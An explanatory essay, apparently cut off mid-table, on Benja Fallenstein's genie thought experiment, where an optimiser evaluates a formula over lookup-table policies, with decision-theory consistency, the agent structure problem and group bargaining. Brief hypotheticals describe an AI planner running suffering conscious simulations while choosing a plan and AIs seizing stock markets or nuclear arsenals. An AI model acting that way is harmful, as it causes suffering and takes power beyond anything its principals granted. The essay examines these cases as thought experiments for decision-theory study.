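# Choosing a Formula for an Optimiser to Evaluate over Possible Policies

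## A genie, a formula and a set of lookup tables

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it cannot be sure what each will lead to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved its best-known result in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences are consistent in a few specific ways, it behaves as if it had given every possible outcome a number, called a utility, and always took the option with the highest average utility. In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Benja Fallenstein (2012) used a thought experiment to argue that anyone who wants to steer the future in a consistent direction should accept most of the conditions behind this result. In the thought experiment, an agent has a genie, an idealised optimiser that can consider every complete plan of behaviour open to the agent. Each plan is a giant lookup table with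 an answer for every situation. The agent only has to write a formula, which the genie evaluates to choose one of the tables.

In this arrangement, the genie works out what each plan would lead to, while the agent must state, without the genie's help, which outcomes would be worth having. Fallenstein remarked in passing that no unmodified human could write an exact formula for their own preferences, but that someone might write one for a paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that wants only paperclips.

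### The puzzle behind the genie

In decision theory, whether an agent's choice is rational depends partly on what it would choose in other situations. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea breaks one of the theory's rules, although each preference is harmless alone. Fallenstein thought this made sense in a laboratory, where an experimenter can offer one person ten lotteries with small prizes and check whether the answers are consistent. But a person deciding how to save the world will face one particular set of options, once, and it is unclear why their choices from other sets of options should matter.

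Fallenstein replies that people can't picture beforehand the exact options they will face, so they need principles that hold across many possible sets of options. A perfect Bayesian wouldn't need such principles, because it could work out what it would do in every conceivable situation and write all the answers into one table. Its only choice in life would then be between that table and the others it could have written.

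A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. Suppose a commuter's prior, the probability before the evidence, is 30% for rain tomorrow. The commuter then hears a forecast of rain from a forecaster who predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. The probability of a rain forecast and a wet day is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of a rain forecast and a dry day is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The commuter's posterior, the probability after the evidence, is therefore 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. A perfect Bayesian does this for every hypothesis and every observation without approximating. Fallenstein mentions a version that starts from the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and which no computer can calculate.

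Fallenstein compares the perfect Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824. No real engine can turn a larger share of its heat into work than a Carnot engine running between the same two temperatures. Nobody can build one, since it would have to run without friction and infinitely slowly, but engineers use it to work out how far a real engine falls short and where the losses arise. The comparison seems fair on Fallenstein's main point, that an unattainable ideal can still guide a builder. It is looser when it comes to measurement, because anyone can compute Carnot's limit from two temperatures, but there is no equally simple figure for how far a given person falls short of perfect reasoning.

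We wanted general principles because people are limited, so it is awkward that the theory describes a being without limits. Fallenstein found it annoying to let practical concerns back into the ideal picture and introduced the genie to keep them out. The genie has the computing power, but the human has the preferences and must write the formula without being able to survey the tables. The formula therefore has to rank whatever options the genie might turn out to have, including sets of options that never come up, so hypothetical choices matter even for someone who will make only one choice.

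Fallenstein calls the genie an AI and immediately adds that it is physically impossible, since AIs, like humans, can only approximate a perfect Bayesian. Near the end of the post, Fallenstein warns that the whole picture is a metaphor, and that anyone who actually sets out to program such a system should not use it as an excuse to stop at expected utility theory.

A formula here is an exact expression. "Make people's lives go well" does not qualify, because the genie would have to supply the meaning of every word in it. Fallenstein says in a one-sentence parenthesis, without argument, that an unmodified human *won't* be able to write a formula for their own preferences, but that "we *might* be able to" write one for a paperclip maximiser. The word "unmodified" leaves open whether a person with an enhanced mind could write one for their own preferences.

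A paperclip maximiser ranks options only by how many paperclips it expects to exist as a result. LessWrong defines its utility in more detail, as proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The agent may misjudge what its actions will do and still count as a paperclip maximiser, so long as it prefers, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one from which it expects more paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but they matter to it only as means or obstacles. It suits Fallenstein's purpose because it cares about one countable thing and never has to weigh that thing against anything else, though its formula would still need an exact definition of a paperclip.

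### What a table contains, and how many there are

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible sequence of observations. An everyday plan, by contrast, usually gives no guidance once something unexpected happens. Most policies that people care about have a short description. A lookup table is a policy in its longest form, with one row for each sequence of observations. The agent finds the row that matches what it has observed so far and takes the action listed there instead of computing one.

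A small example, adapted from Adlam, McQueen and Waegell's *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), shows the form. On each of three mornings, a commuter looks out of the window, sees that it is dry (D) or raining (R), and either walks or takes the bus. The commuter's rule is to take the bus if it is raining or if it rained the morning before, which leaves the path muddy.

| Observations so far | Action |
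|---|---|
| D | walk |
| R | bus |
| D, D | walk |
| D, R | bus |
| R, D | bus |
| R, R | bus |
| D, D, D | walk |
| D, D, R | bus |
| D, R, D | bus |
| D, R, R | bus |
| R, D, D | walk |
| R, D, R | bus |
| R, R, D | bus |
| R, R, R | bus |

The table has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows. Each row can hold either action independently of the rest, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different tables, and choosing a policy means choosing one of them. Most of these tables follow no rule that anyone would think of. In general, a table is a function from observation sequences to actions. With *k* possible observations per step and *T* steps, it has *k* + *k*² + … + *kᵀ* rows, and with *m* possible actions, the number of tables is *m* raised to the number of rows. With a fourth morning, the commuter's table would have 30 rows, and there would be a little over a billion possible tables.

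The rows list only what the commuter has observed. They don't need to list past actions, because anyone who has the table can work those out from the earlier rows. If past actions were included, there would be 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 rows, and the commuter could never reach 28 of them, whatever actions the table specified. An agent can still choose at random by treating the result of a coin toss as one more observation.

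The tables soon become too large and too numerous to manage. Suppose an agent receives one byte of input per step, roughly one letter of English text. A byte has 256 possible values, so after ten steps the table has 256 + 256² + … + 256¹⁰ rows, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Even with only two actions to choose from, the number of possible tables would take more than 10²³ digits to write down. This is still a small case, with a last step. Fallenstein assumes that the genie has a finite number of options, which guarantees that at least one is best. With infinitely many tables, there may be no best one. For example, if an agent will receive as many paperclips as the number it names, any table can be improved by putting a larger number in it.

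### Earlier versions of the single choice

The idea of settling everything in one choice was in use long before 2012. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern defined a "strategy" as a complete plan that specifies what a player will do in every possible situation, for any information the player might have at that point. They pointed out that a player who commits to a strategy before the first move loses no freedom, since the strategy can depend on anything the player would learn during the game. This greatly simplified the theory, because a game with hundreds of moves becomes one in which each player makes a single choice without knowing the others' choices.

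Leonard Savage extended the thought from games to a whole life. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he remarked that a person has in principle only one decision to make, how to live, and might make it once and for all. He connected this with the proverb "look before you leap", but thought its extreme form ridiculous because nobody could come close to envisaging every policy for a lifetime in full detail. He therefore worked with what he called small worlds, decision problems with a handful of states and consequences, such as whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl that already holds five good ones. He admitted that he had no complete account of how to isolate a small world from the large one. Fallenstein instead keeps the large problem and gives it to something that could solve it.

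Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a "table-driven agent" as an example of a design that fails. The agent is a program of a few lines that adds each new percept to a stored sequence and looks up the action for the whole sequence. It would do exactly what its designer wanted if the table were filled in correctly, but the table would be far too large. Russell and Norvig estimate that chess alone would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. No designer would have time to fill in the table, and no agent could learn the entries from experience. Russell and Norvig conclude that the field's task is to get the same behaviour from a small program, much as a few lines of code on a pocket calculator replaced printed tables of square roots.

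Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent is easy to confuse with their "simple reflex agent", which responds only to the present percept. Adlam and colleagues give the thermostat as the standard example of a reflex agent. Only four of the commuter's 16,384 tables respond to the day's weather in a fixed way, and the muddy-path rule is not among them because it depends on the previous morning. A full table can make actions depend on the past in any way, so it can also represent the behaviour of an agent that learns.

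### What a table leaves out

A lookup table doesn't show how much computation went into filling it in. One commenter under Fallenstein's post objected that compiling a complete table would take "vastly more computational resources than the universe is capable of holding" and would have to be finished before the agent could do anything. This is plainly right as a complaint about practice, and Fallenstein had granted it in advance. Real agents also constantly decide whether to keep thinking or act on a rough answer, and that decision can matter a great deal. The idealisation removes it, because all the thinking is done before anyone chooses between the tables.

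The table also omits information about delay, for a related reason. If each step is a move, a chess player who thinks for three minutes has the same table as one who plays the same moves instantly. If each step is a second instead, the slow player's table has "do nothing" in 180 successive rows, but this represents the delay as something the player chose to do. It doesn't show that the player needed the time and would have blundered without it. The shorter steps also multiply the number of rows.

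The table also omits the process that produces the answers. The commuter may apply the muddy-path rule, consult a printed copy of the fourteen rows, or do a long expected utility calculation every morning that always gives the same answers as the rule. These are all the same policy, so a formula whose only input is the table must give them the same score.

For most purposes that is harmless, since people do not usually mind how their tools work so long as they work. But Fallenstein thought it dangerous to build that indifference into decision theory. A person might reasonably object to an AI that has planned their whole life in detail, even if the life turns out well. A strict ban on caring about the planning process might even forbid someone to object when the AI runs conscious simulations of people. Fallenstein told a commenter that the point concerned terminal values, the things people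 want for their own sake. Everyone agrees that it is reasonable to care about an algorithm as a means to good results, but it is tempting to assume that nobody could care about it in any other way. Fallenstein could imagine a researcher making that mistake merely because it simplified a proof about AIs that modify themselves.

The difficulty is greater for a genie than for an ordinary planner because a genie has so many plans to consider. Suppose it wants to know how the people of a village would respond to a new road, and the only accurate method is to simulate them in such detail that the simulated villagers have experiences. If most of the plans would make the village miserable, the genie will put many simulated villagers through bad plans before it settles on one that treats the real villagers well. A second genie uses statistics about villages instead and selects the same table, so the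 table contains no evidence of what the first genie did to the simulated villagers, even if that was terrible.

Fallenstein's answer is to let the agent care about any feature of the world, including the genie's computations. This works well for computing that the genie does after it has chosen a table. It is less clear how it could work for the computing that goes into the choice, because no table can prevent a simulation that the genie has already run in order to select it. One could treat the genie's internal steps as actions, and include "run this simulation" in the table alongside "build the road". But something would then have to choose among these larger tables, and the computing it did to choose would raise the same problem. An agent that cares how the planning is done would probably have to constrain the genie separately, before it starts.

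### Whether agent-like behaviour needs agent-like structure

If a table can reproduce any behaviour, then behaviour alone may reveal very little about what goes on inside a system. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The architecture he had in mind is roughly a goal, a model of the world, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach the goal.

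Garrabrant did not accept a giant lookup table as a counterexample, even though it could behave like a brilliant planner without any planning inside. Perhaps the only way to obtain such a table is to have something agent-like search for it. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allowed the architecture to be in the program itself, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to somebody's attention. In Fallenstein's story, for example, a genie that contains a great deal of planning finds and hands over a table that contains none. If Garrabrant's conjecture is true, someone who dislikes what goes on during planning cannot escape it by asking for a finished table, because the planning will have happened before they receive the table.

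The question has proved hard even to state precisely. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) described an attempt he made with a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Their working idea of an agent had three parts: a world-model that changes as observations come in, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose between those results. The approach is to run every policy in some large class in every environment in another large class, score each policy, discard the low scorers, and ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. The environments need to be varied because, if they were all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" would pass every test even though nobody would call it an agent.

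Lookup tables defeat this scheme, because for every policy that scores well there is a table with the same score. Altair's remedy is to cap the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every observation sequence, so its length grows exponentially with time, while a program that computes the same answers can stay short. If the cap is too tight, however, it will also exclude genuine agents. Another option is to require robustness by enlarging the class of environments until any given finite table lacks the rows it would need. Altair hoped for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy could have, based on its description length, running time and score. He did not claim to have even a conjecture, since most of the objects in the statement were still undefined, and he said that a disproof would be just as exciting.

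In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood, a member of the same team, made the length test exact. Suppose that a closed box has correctly answered *N* different questions, and that all the questions and answers are distinct strings. Any program that stores every pair, even in the most compact code possible, needs at least 2*N* × log₂(2*N*) bits. For a thousand questions, that is about 21,900 bits, or less than three kilobytes. A shorter program cannot be a lookup table, though it may still be computing some other function that happens to agree on those thousand questions.

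Readers of the post doubted that the distinction between looking up and computing mattered. One saw a continuous range of cases between the two. Another held that computing a function is, for practical purposes, a very good way of compressing its table, and that the difference would matter only to someone who cared about side effects such as waste heat or "imputed qualia", experiences one might attribute to the process. Harwood replied that a finite table eventually runs out of rows, so knowing that a system is a table helps predict its behaviour on untried inputs. He agreed that there would be little difference if a table had a row for every possible input. Fallenstein's tables do, so Harwood's reason for caring about structure doesn't apply to the genie. That leaves the exception for side effects, which the critic mentioned almost as a joke but which covers the simulated villagers.

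More recent work has proved theorems, though about something weaker than architecture. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that receive a goal, see the full state of their environment and choose actions. They proved that if such an agent does nearly as well as possible on a rich enough set of goals with many steps, then the probabilities that govern the environment can be recovered by offering the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. For example, a faulty door might open on 70% of tries. Before making 100 tries, the agent must commit itself to either "at most *k* openings" or "more than *k*". As *k* increases, a competent agent will switch from the second commitment to the first somewhere near 70, so the switching point provides an estimate of the probability.

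The error in a recovered probability *P* is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))), where *n* is the greatest number of successive sub-goals that the agent can handle and *δ* is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 10%, the error is at most about 0.075. The method recovers nothing from agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action, and Richens and colleagues showed that no other method would do better. They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

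This does not answer Garrabrant, because the proof uses only the policy. A giant lookup table with the goal in each row's key would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner, and one could recover the same probabilities by querying it. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, though the word "model" can suggest the stronger claim. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a bare policy can count as containing one.

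Two papers from early 2026 relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, so randomising does not let an agent avoid encoding its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required good performance only on average and examined what an agent's memory has to keep. Two histories can end in the same observation but call for opposite bets on what will happen next, with "yes" correct after one and "no" correct after the other, each with a probability of at least 75%. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet wrongly part of the time. If such clashes occur in 30% of the tests, its performance falls short of the best possible by at least a tenth on average.

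Nayebi describes these constraints as "inevitable structural consequences of task competence", but defines memory broadly, as any summary of the past on which the policy depends. The complete past is such a summary. A lookup table whose rows are complete observation histories therefore meets the requirement trivially, because it never confuses two histories that differ in what the agent saw. Nayebi also proves that two successful agents must have the same memory up to relabelling. This result does rule out the table, because the proof assumes that neither agent keeps more distinctions than its tests require, which is a limit on size, like Altair's cap.

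The usual reason for thinking that real agents are not tables is of the same kind. Adlam and colleagues point out that a commuter's table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. They conclude that a system which succeeds across many environments must instead encode how the value of each action depends on such features. This argument is persuasive for brains and computers, which have limited storage, but it does not apply to a genie with unlimited storage. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from Altair's research group Dovetail, calls the general problem a "pre-formal conjecture", and LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, last edited in March 2026, still phrases it as a question.

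## Ranking the options, and what counts as an outcome

Since the agent can't survey the tables beforehand, the first constraint in *Why you must maximize expected utility* is that the formula must rank all the options the genie might face from best to worst, with ties allowed. The genie then takes the highest-ranked option available. So if the agent prefers A when only A and B are available, adding C may lead it to choose C, but not B.

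### One ranking for every set of options

Economists express this with a choice function, *c*, which takes a set of options *S* and returns the ones the agent would be willing to choose. If the agent has an order, written ≽ for "at least as good as", then *c*(*S*) contains every *x* in *S* such that *x* ≽ *y* for all *y* in *S*. Any choice function that comes from an order in this way satisfies contraction consistency, which means that if *x* is in *c*(*S*) and a subset *T* of *S* contains *x*, then *x* is also in *c*(*T*). Removing other options never makes an acceptable option unacceptable. An agent that would choose B from {A, B, C} but would choose only A from {A, B} violates this property.

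If an agent always picks exactly one option, contraction consistency guarantees that its choices put the options in order. One option ranks above another if the agent picks it from the pair. These rankings could fail to form an order only if they went in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. But the agent must also pick something from {A, B, C}. If it picks A, contraction consistency requires it to pick A from {A, C}, but it picks C from that pair. Picking B or C leads to the same kind of contradiction, so there can be no circle. An agent that allows ties must also meet a second condition. If two options tie for best in a small set, then any larger set that contains the small one must have both of them among its best options or neither.

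Without a ranking, a formula would need separate instructions for each set of options. The commuter of the muddy path had 16,384 possible tables, so a ranking of them has 16,384 entries. The genie could draw 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ − 1 different sets from those tables, a number with 4,933 digits. Without a ranking, anyone who could add an option that the agent would never take could also use it to switch the agent's choice between two others.

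### Alice's bonus and the last apple

Fallenstein tests the constraint with the example of Alice, a manager who is setting her team's bonuses. She has just decided to give Bob the same large bonus as last year when the head of another division emails to ask if she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love the project and would suit it exactly, but losing him from his current contract would hurt her team badly, so she decides not to recommend him. She feels bad about this and gives him a larger bonus to make up for it. On reflection, she still thinks the larger bonus is right, simply because she could have recommended him and did not.

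A is the usual bonus, B is the larger bonus, and C is recommending Bob. Before the e-mail, Alice chooses A from {A, B}. Afterwards, she rejects C but chooses B over A, a switch that the constraint forbids.

Qiaochu Yuan, who questioned Fallenstein at length in the comments, suspected that the details of the story obscured its point, and that Alice might be worried about what Bob would think if he found out. Fallenstein replied that Alice would want to give the larger bonus even if nobody ever learned of the e-mail, just as someone might refuse to steal food from a starving person even with no risk of being caught. Yuan then suggested that learning about a project that suits Bob's talents had simply raised Alice's estimate of his value, and that it is reasonable for preferences to change with knowledge. Fallenstein agreed that new knowledge could justify a new choice, but asked how an agent's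 options could ever change without its information changing too, since otherwise no example could illustrate the problem.

Yuan answered with an example about ice cream. One day Alice can choose between chocolate and vanilla, and another day she can also have strawberry. She learns nothing from the extra option about how much she likes the other two, especially if someone draws the day's flavours at random. The constraint looks right here, since someone has no obvious reason to switch from chocolate to vanilla because strawberry is available. But the example doesn't settle the case where Alice cares about having had the opportunity to recommend Bob, whatever she learned about him from it.

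Yuan also proposed deriving the constraint by treating "B or C", the opportunity to choose between B and C, as an option in its own right. The derivation assumes that grouping makes no difference, so that choosing among A, B and C amounts to choosing between A and "B or C", or between "A or B" and C. Choices among any number of options would then follow from choices between pairs. But this seems to assume what Alice denies. If she first rejects C (recommending Bob) in favour of "A or B", she still has to pick a bonus, and for her that is no longer the choice she faced before the e-mail.

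Good manners can produce the same pattern. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a basket, but would have taken it if there had been a second one. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells another of Sen's cases, in which a friend offers a guest two desserts and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes a small apple over a big one. These choices form a cycle, although each makes sense on its own.

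Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host puts them in the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to rush over and take it. Sen also pointed out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. Someone who can't rank two careers still has to take one. They can choose sensibly by ruling out any career that is worse than another on offer. Fallenstein's constraint is stricter, because it requires the formula to rank every pair of options or treat them as tied.

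One reply to Sen's cases is that their descriptions of the options leave too much out. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two apples, and a guest can consistently rank "nothing" between them. The philosopher John Broome examined this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, which Mamou sets out in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He says that staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. Once he counts these as two different ways of staying at home, his preferences form an order, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

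Broome thought there had to be a limit on splitting options, since the constraint would forbid nothing if people could split them whenever they liked. He suggested that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, they may count as different, but a rational person must be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. As Mamou applies them, both principles count against Maurice, because his two ways of staying at home become either the same outcome or equally good ones.

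James Dreier, another philosopher, found this too strict and wanted to know only whether Maurice really cares about the alternative he turned down. His test is an imaginary choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome", and Maurice passes if he prefers the latter. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She would presumably still rather ski than stay at home, whatever the alternative, so she fails the test. Her reason looks no worse than Maurice's, but it concerns how she feels in Rome, so Dreier's test seems wrong to check only how she feels about staying at home.

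### What an outcome contains

Fallenstein is more permissive than Broome and says that Alice can "care about anything she damn well likes", but her formula has to record what she cares about, and it does so through outcomes. Fallenstein defines a function *f* that takes a complete description of the world's past, present and future (a world-history) and returns a data structure (the outcome) containing exactly the information that matters to the agent's terminal values. If *f*(*w*) = *f*(*v*) for two world-histories *w* and *v*, the difference between them does not matter to the agent. An agent must therefore be indifferent between two courses of action that always produce the same outcome.

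The requirement that an outcome include everything that matters is standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with someone deciding whether to buy cocoa or lemonade for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is not a satisfactory outcome because lemonade is better on a hot day than a cold one. The description has to include the weather, and if a friend who prefers cocoa will share the drink, it may have to include that too.

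Fallenstein puts more weight on leaving out everything else. The atoms in the sun can be arranged in countless ways that make no difference to anybody, and all of them should give the same outcome. One commenter wondered whether an outcome could be anything less than the complete state of everything the agent might affect. Nobody could calculate with a complete state, but a partial one requires some way to determine what to leave out. Fallenstein's definition uses the agent's terminal values for this, which is clear in principle, but how useful it is depends on how well the agent knows those values.

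Under this definition, an agent can still care about how a result comes about, because the agent's actions are part of the world-history too. Alice's outcomes could therefore include both the size of Bob's bonus and whether the company could have given him the new project but decided not to. She prefers the usual bonus if the company has not passed Bob over, and the larger one if it has. The e-mail then changes which outcomes she can still reach, but not how she ranks them.

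In ordinary life, Alice would never need to compare an outcome in which the e-mail arrives with one in which it doesn't, because she doesn't decide whether it is sent. But a genie might find a table in which she mentions in the spring that Bob is too busy to move, and as a result nobody writes to her. Her formula must therefore also rank "usual bonus, never considered" against "larger bonus, passed over". A genie may have to make comparisons as artificial as Dreier's.

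It is less clear that "could have" belongs in a description of how the world actually goes. The e-mail and Alice's reply are events, but the fact that she could have replied differently is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson in which people can value facts about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Fallenstein's treatment of Alice needs something similar, because a record of events alone might not distinguish a manager who held Bob back from one who had no say.

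### No reference to "this agent"

Fallenstein places just one restriction on a direction for steering the world. It may depend only on features of the world, not on which agent is steering. Suppose Alice and Carol each have an AI, and the two AIs have the same preferences and the same prior. They share what they learn, so they also have the same posterior. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets, and Carol's has seized the world's nuclear arsenals and guards them well. Neither wants to destroy Earth, but only Carol's could. Alice's AI couldn't even bribe Carol's to do it. If an AI's preferences depend on whether it could destroy Earth if it wanted to, the two AIs have a conflict of interest, even though their programmers gave them identical preferences.

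Yuan did not see why this meant that they were steering in different directions, since agents with the same aims might act differently for game-theoretic reasons. Fallenstein responded with a sharper version, in which each AI wants above all for Earth to survive. If it can destroy Earth within the next month, it also wants as many paperclips as possible, and otherwise as many staples as possible. Carol's AI therefore wants paperclips and Alice's wants staples. If a freak accident wipes out Alice's AI in two months' time, the world ends up covered in paperclips, and if it wipes out Carol's, in staples.

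The AIs could agree in advance that the survivor would carry on the other's work, but Fallenstein notes that they may have no reason to, because neither is averse to risk. If each has an even chance of surviving, half the world for certain is worth no more to it than an even chance of the whole world. Fallenstein thought that two agents steering in the same direction ought to be in a partnership game, in which both get the same payoff whatever strategies they play, but these two AIs are clearly not in one.

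Yuan answered that this depends on what "same" means. Two AIs might run identical programs that each try to monopolise the planet's resources. One AI's gain is the other's loss, yet in a reasonable sense they have the same preferences. If their preferences count as different because "this agent" in the program means a different AI in each case, then the two AIs in Fallenstein's example never had the same preferences either, since the paperclip-and-staple rule also refers to "this agent". Yuan added that the problem goes away if the rule depends on whether *any* agent running this program can destroy Earth. Carol's AI can, so both AIs would make paperclips.

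Fallenstein thought that the two of them didn't disagree much. A program that makes one product if "this agent" is Alice's AI and the other if it is Carol's has no coherent direction of its own. Fallenstein called it a function that returns a direction once someone has filled in the name, but conceded that whether this is the best meaning of "same direction" is a question of definition. So the example of the two AIs gives a reason to keep preferences that refer to "this agent" out of a formula meant to specify where the world should go, but it doesn't prove that such preferences are irrational.

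The ban would be controversial as a rule for preferences in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an outcome can distinguish a lie told by the deciding agent from a lie told by someone else, which helps to fit moral duties into decision theory. For example, someone might refuse to tell one lie even to prevent two strangers from lying. Fallenstein's ban still allows this preference, because Alice can write "Alice does not lie", and Alice is part of the world. The ban excludes only "whoever is following this formula does not lie". If Carol writes "Carol does not lie", she and Alice each have a coherent goal, though their goals differ.

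The ban matters more when there is a genie, because "I" could then mean either the person who writes the formula or the AI that carries it out. Alice's first thought was that Bob should get a larger bonus if *I* could have recommended him. If she replaces "I" with "Alice", her AI will take account of what she could have done for Bob, but not what the AI could have done. If she writes "the company", the rule covers opportunities that she never had. Fallenstein leaves her to work out which she wants. Likewise, someone who doesn't want an AI to plan their whole life should ask for all AIs to refrain from it, because if the formula rules out planning only by "this AI", the genie could build another AI to do it.

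### When several agents bargain

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, raised a problem that better descriptions don't obviously solve. In standard procedures for reaching a joint decision, the order of two options depends on what else is available, but it seems essential to a direction that the order shouldn't depend on this.

Suppose two business partners get nothing unless they agree. One procedure, based on a 1975 proposal by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, divides each partner's utility from an option by the most that partner could get from any available option. It then picks the option for which the smaller of the two fractions is largest.

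| Option | Utility to first partner | Utility to second partner | Smaller fraction without C | Smaller fraction with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 75% | 50% |
| B | 8 | 6 | 67% | 67% |
| C | 12 | 1 | – | 11% |

Without C, the partners choose A. When C becomes available, they reject it but switch from A to B, because C raises the most that the first partner could hope for.

John Nash's better-known rule maximises the product of what the partners gain by agreeing. Under this rule they choose A whether or not C is available, since the products are 54 for A, 48 for B and 12 for C. But the choice also depends on what each partner could do alone. If the first partner receives an outside job offer worth 4, that partner's gain falls to 2 from A and 4 from B, while the second partner's gains stay at 9 and 6. The products become 18 for A and 24 for B, so the partners choose B, although neither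 option has changed and nobody takes the outside job.

Dai asked whether this meant that a group can't have a coherent direction, and if so, what it has instead. He then asked the same about a single person. If a human is best understood as a group of sub-agents that stand for different values or moral theories, perhaps a human has no such direction either.

Fallenstein was inclined to agree about groups, at least when nothing fixes how much power each member has. The example is a paperclip maximiser, Clippy, and a staple maximiser, Staples. Fallenstein expects paperclips everywhere if both have been nearly certain from the start that Clippy controls the universe, and staples everywhere if they have been nearly certain that Staples does.

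They might do better if a coin toss determines who is in control. Suppose that on heads, Clippy controls a universe with room for either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. On tails, Staples controls it, and it has room for either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. If each makes its own product when in control, Clippy expects an average of 5 × 10⁹ paperclips and Staples expects as many staples. If each makes the other's product instead, both averages rise to 5 × 10¹⁹. So if the coin lands heads, Fallenstein expects Clippy to fill the universe with staples.

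Stuart Armstrong argued that Nash's rule can't be correct, because it gives a different answer once Clippy learns that it has sole control. Fallenstein solved this by applying the rule to the probabilities the two agents held before the coin toss and then keeping to the result. Clippy makes staples on heads because its payoff on tails depends on its willingness to do so.

Fallenstein wasn't sure that Nash's rule was right, and suggested a more general idea. Each member gets a fixed, non-negative weight that represents its bargaining power, and the group maximises the weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + …. The weights depend on the scales of the utility functions, so doubling one member's utility function means halving that member's weight. With equal weights, the business partners' totals are 15 for A, 14 for B and 13 for C, so they choose A whether or not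 C is available. Equal weights also give the right answer for Clippy and Staples, since 10²⁰ of either product adds more to the sum than 10¹⁰ of the other.

Fallenstein described this as an intuition, not a worked-out proposal, and it doesn't explain where the weights come from. Another commenter pointed to a theorem by the LessWrong user Nisan as a justification. If a group can randomise between its policies, then any policy that no member could improve on without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem guarantees weights only for a given set of policies, and a different set may need different ones. If the group works out its best compromise first and derives the weights from that, it has already used the available options to make its choice, so Dai's problem returns when the group sets its weights.

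For a single person, Fallenstein was tempted to reject the idea of bargaining sub-agents. He thought people should see it as their responsibility to choose one direction, and that they could do this by giving weights to their different goals. He thought that someone who looks to laws of rationality to dictate the correct trade-off is trying to pass off that responsibility. Dai didn't see why responsibility came into it. He felt bound to keep his promises and little else, and was ready to try bargaining theory, moral philosophy or anything else that might help him work out what his preferences were or should be. He asked what choosing a direction would mean as an approach he could explore. To weight their goals, someone who values both honesty and kindness would have to write down how much of one is worth how much of the other before the genie looked at any table.

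## What a formula can and cannot single out

How precisely a formula can single out a policy depends on what its author may mention in it. If the author may mention every act after every possible history, then for any policy, however silly, some formula ranks it first. A formula that may only add up rewards for the agent's present situation and act can't express even some very simple goals.

### A formula for every table

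In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained how to write a formula that ranks any chosen policy first, though he noted that others had found the method before him. The formula sets *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the chosen policy takes act *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise, then adds up these points over time. The chosen policy earns a point at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

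Suppose the commuter is planning for two mornings. Monday is certain to be dry, and there is a 30% chance of rain on Tuesday. The table has three rows, one for Monday, one for a dry Tuesday and one for a rainy Tuesday, so there are 2³ = 8 possible tables. Someone wants the genie to choose a perverse one, in which the commuter takes the bus when it is dry and walks when it rains. The formula gives a point for each act that matches this table.

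| Monday (dry) | Tuesday if dry | Tuesday if wet | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
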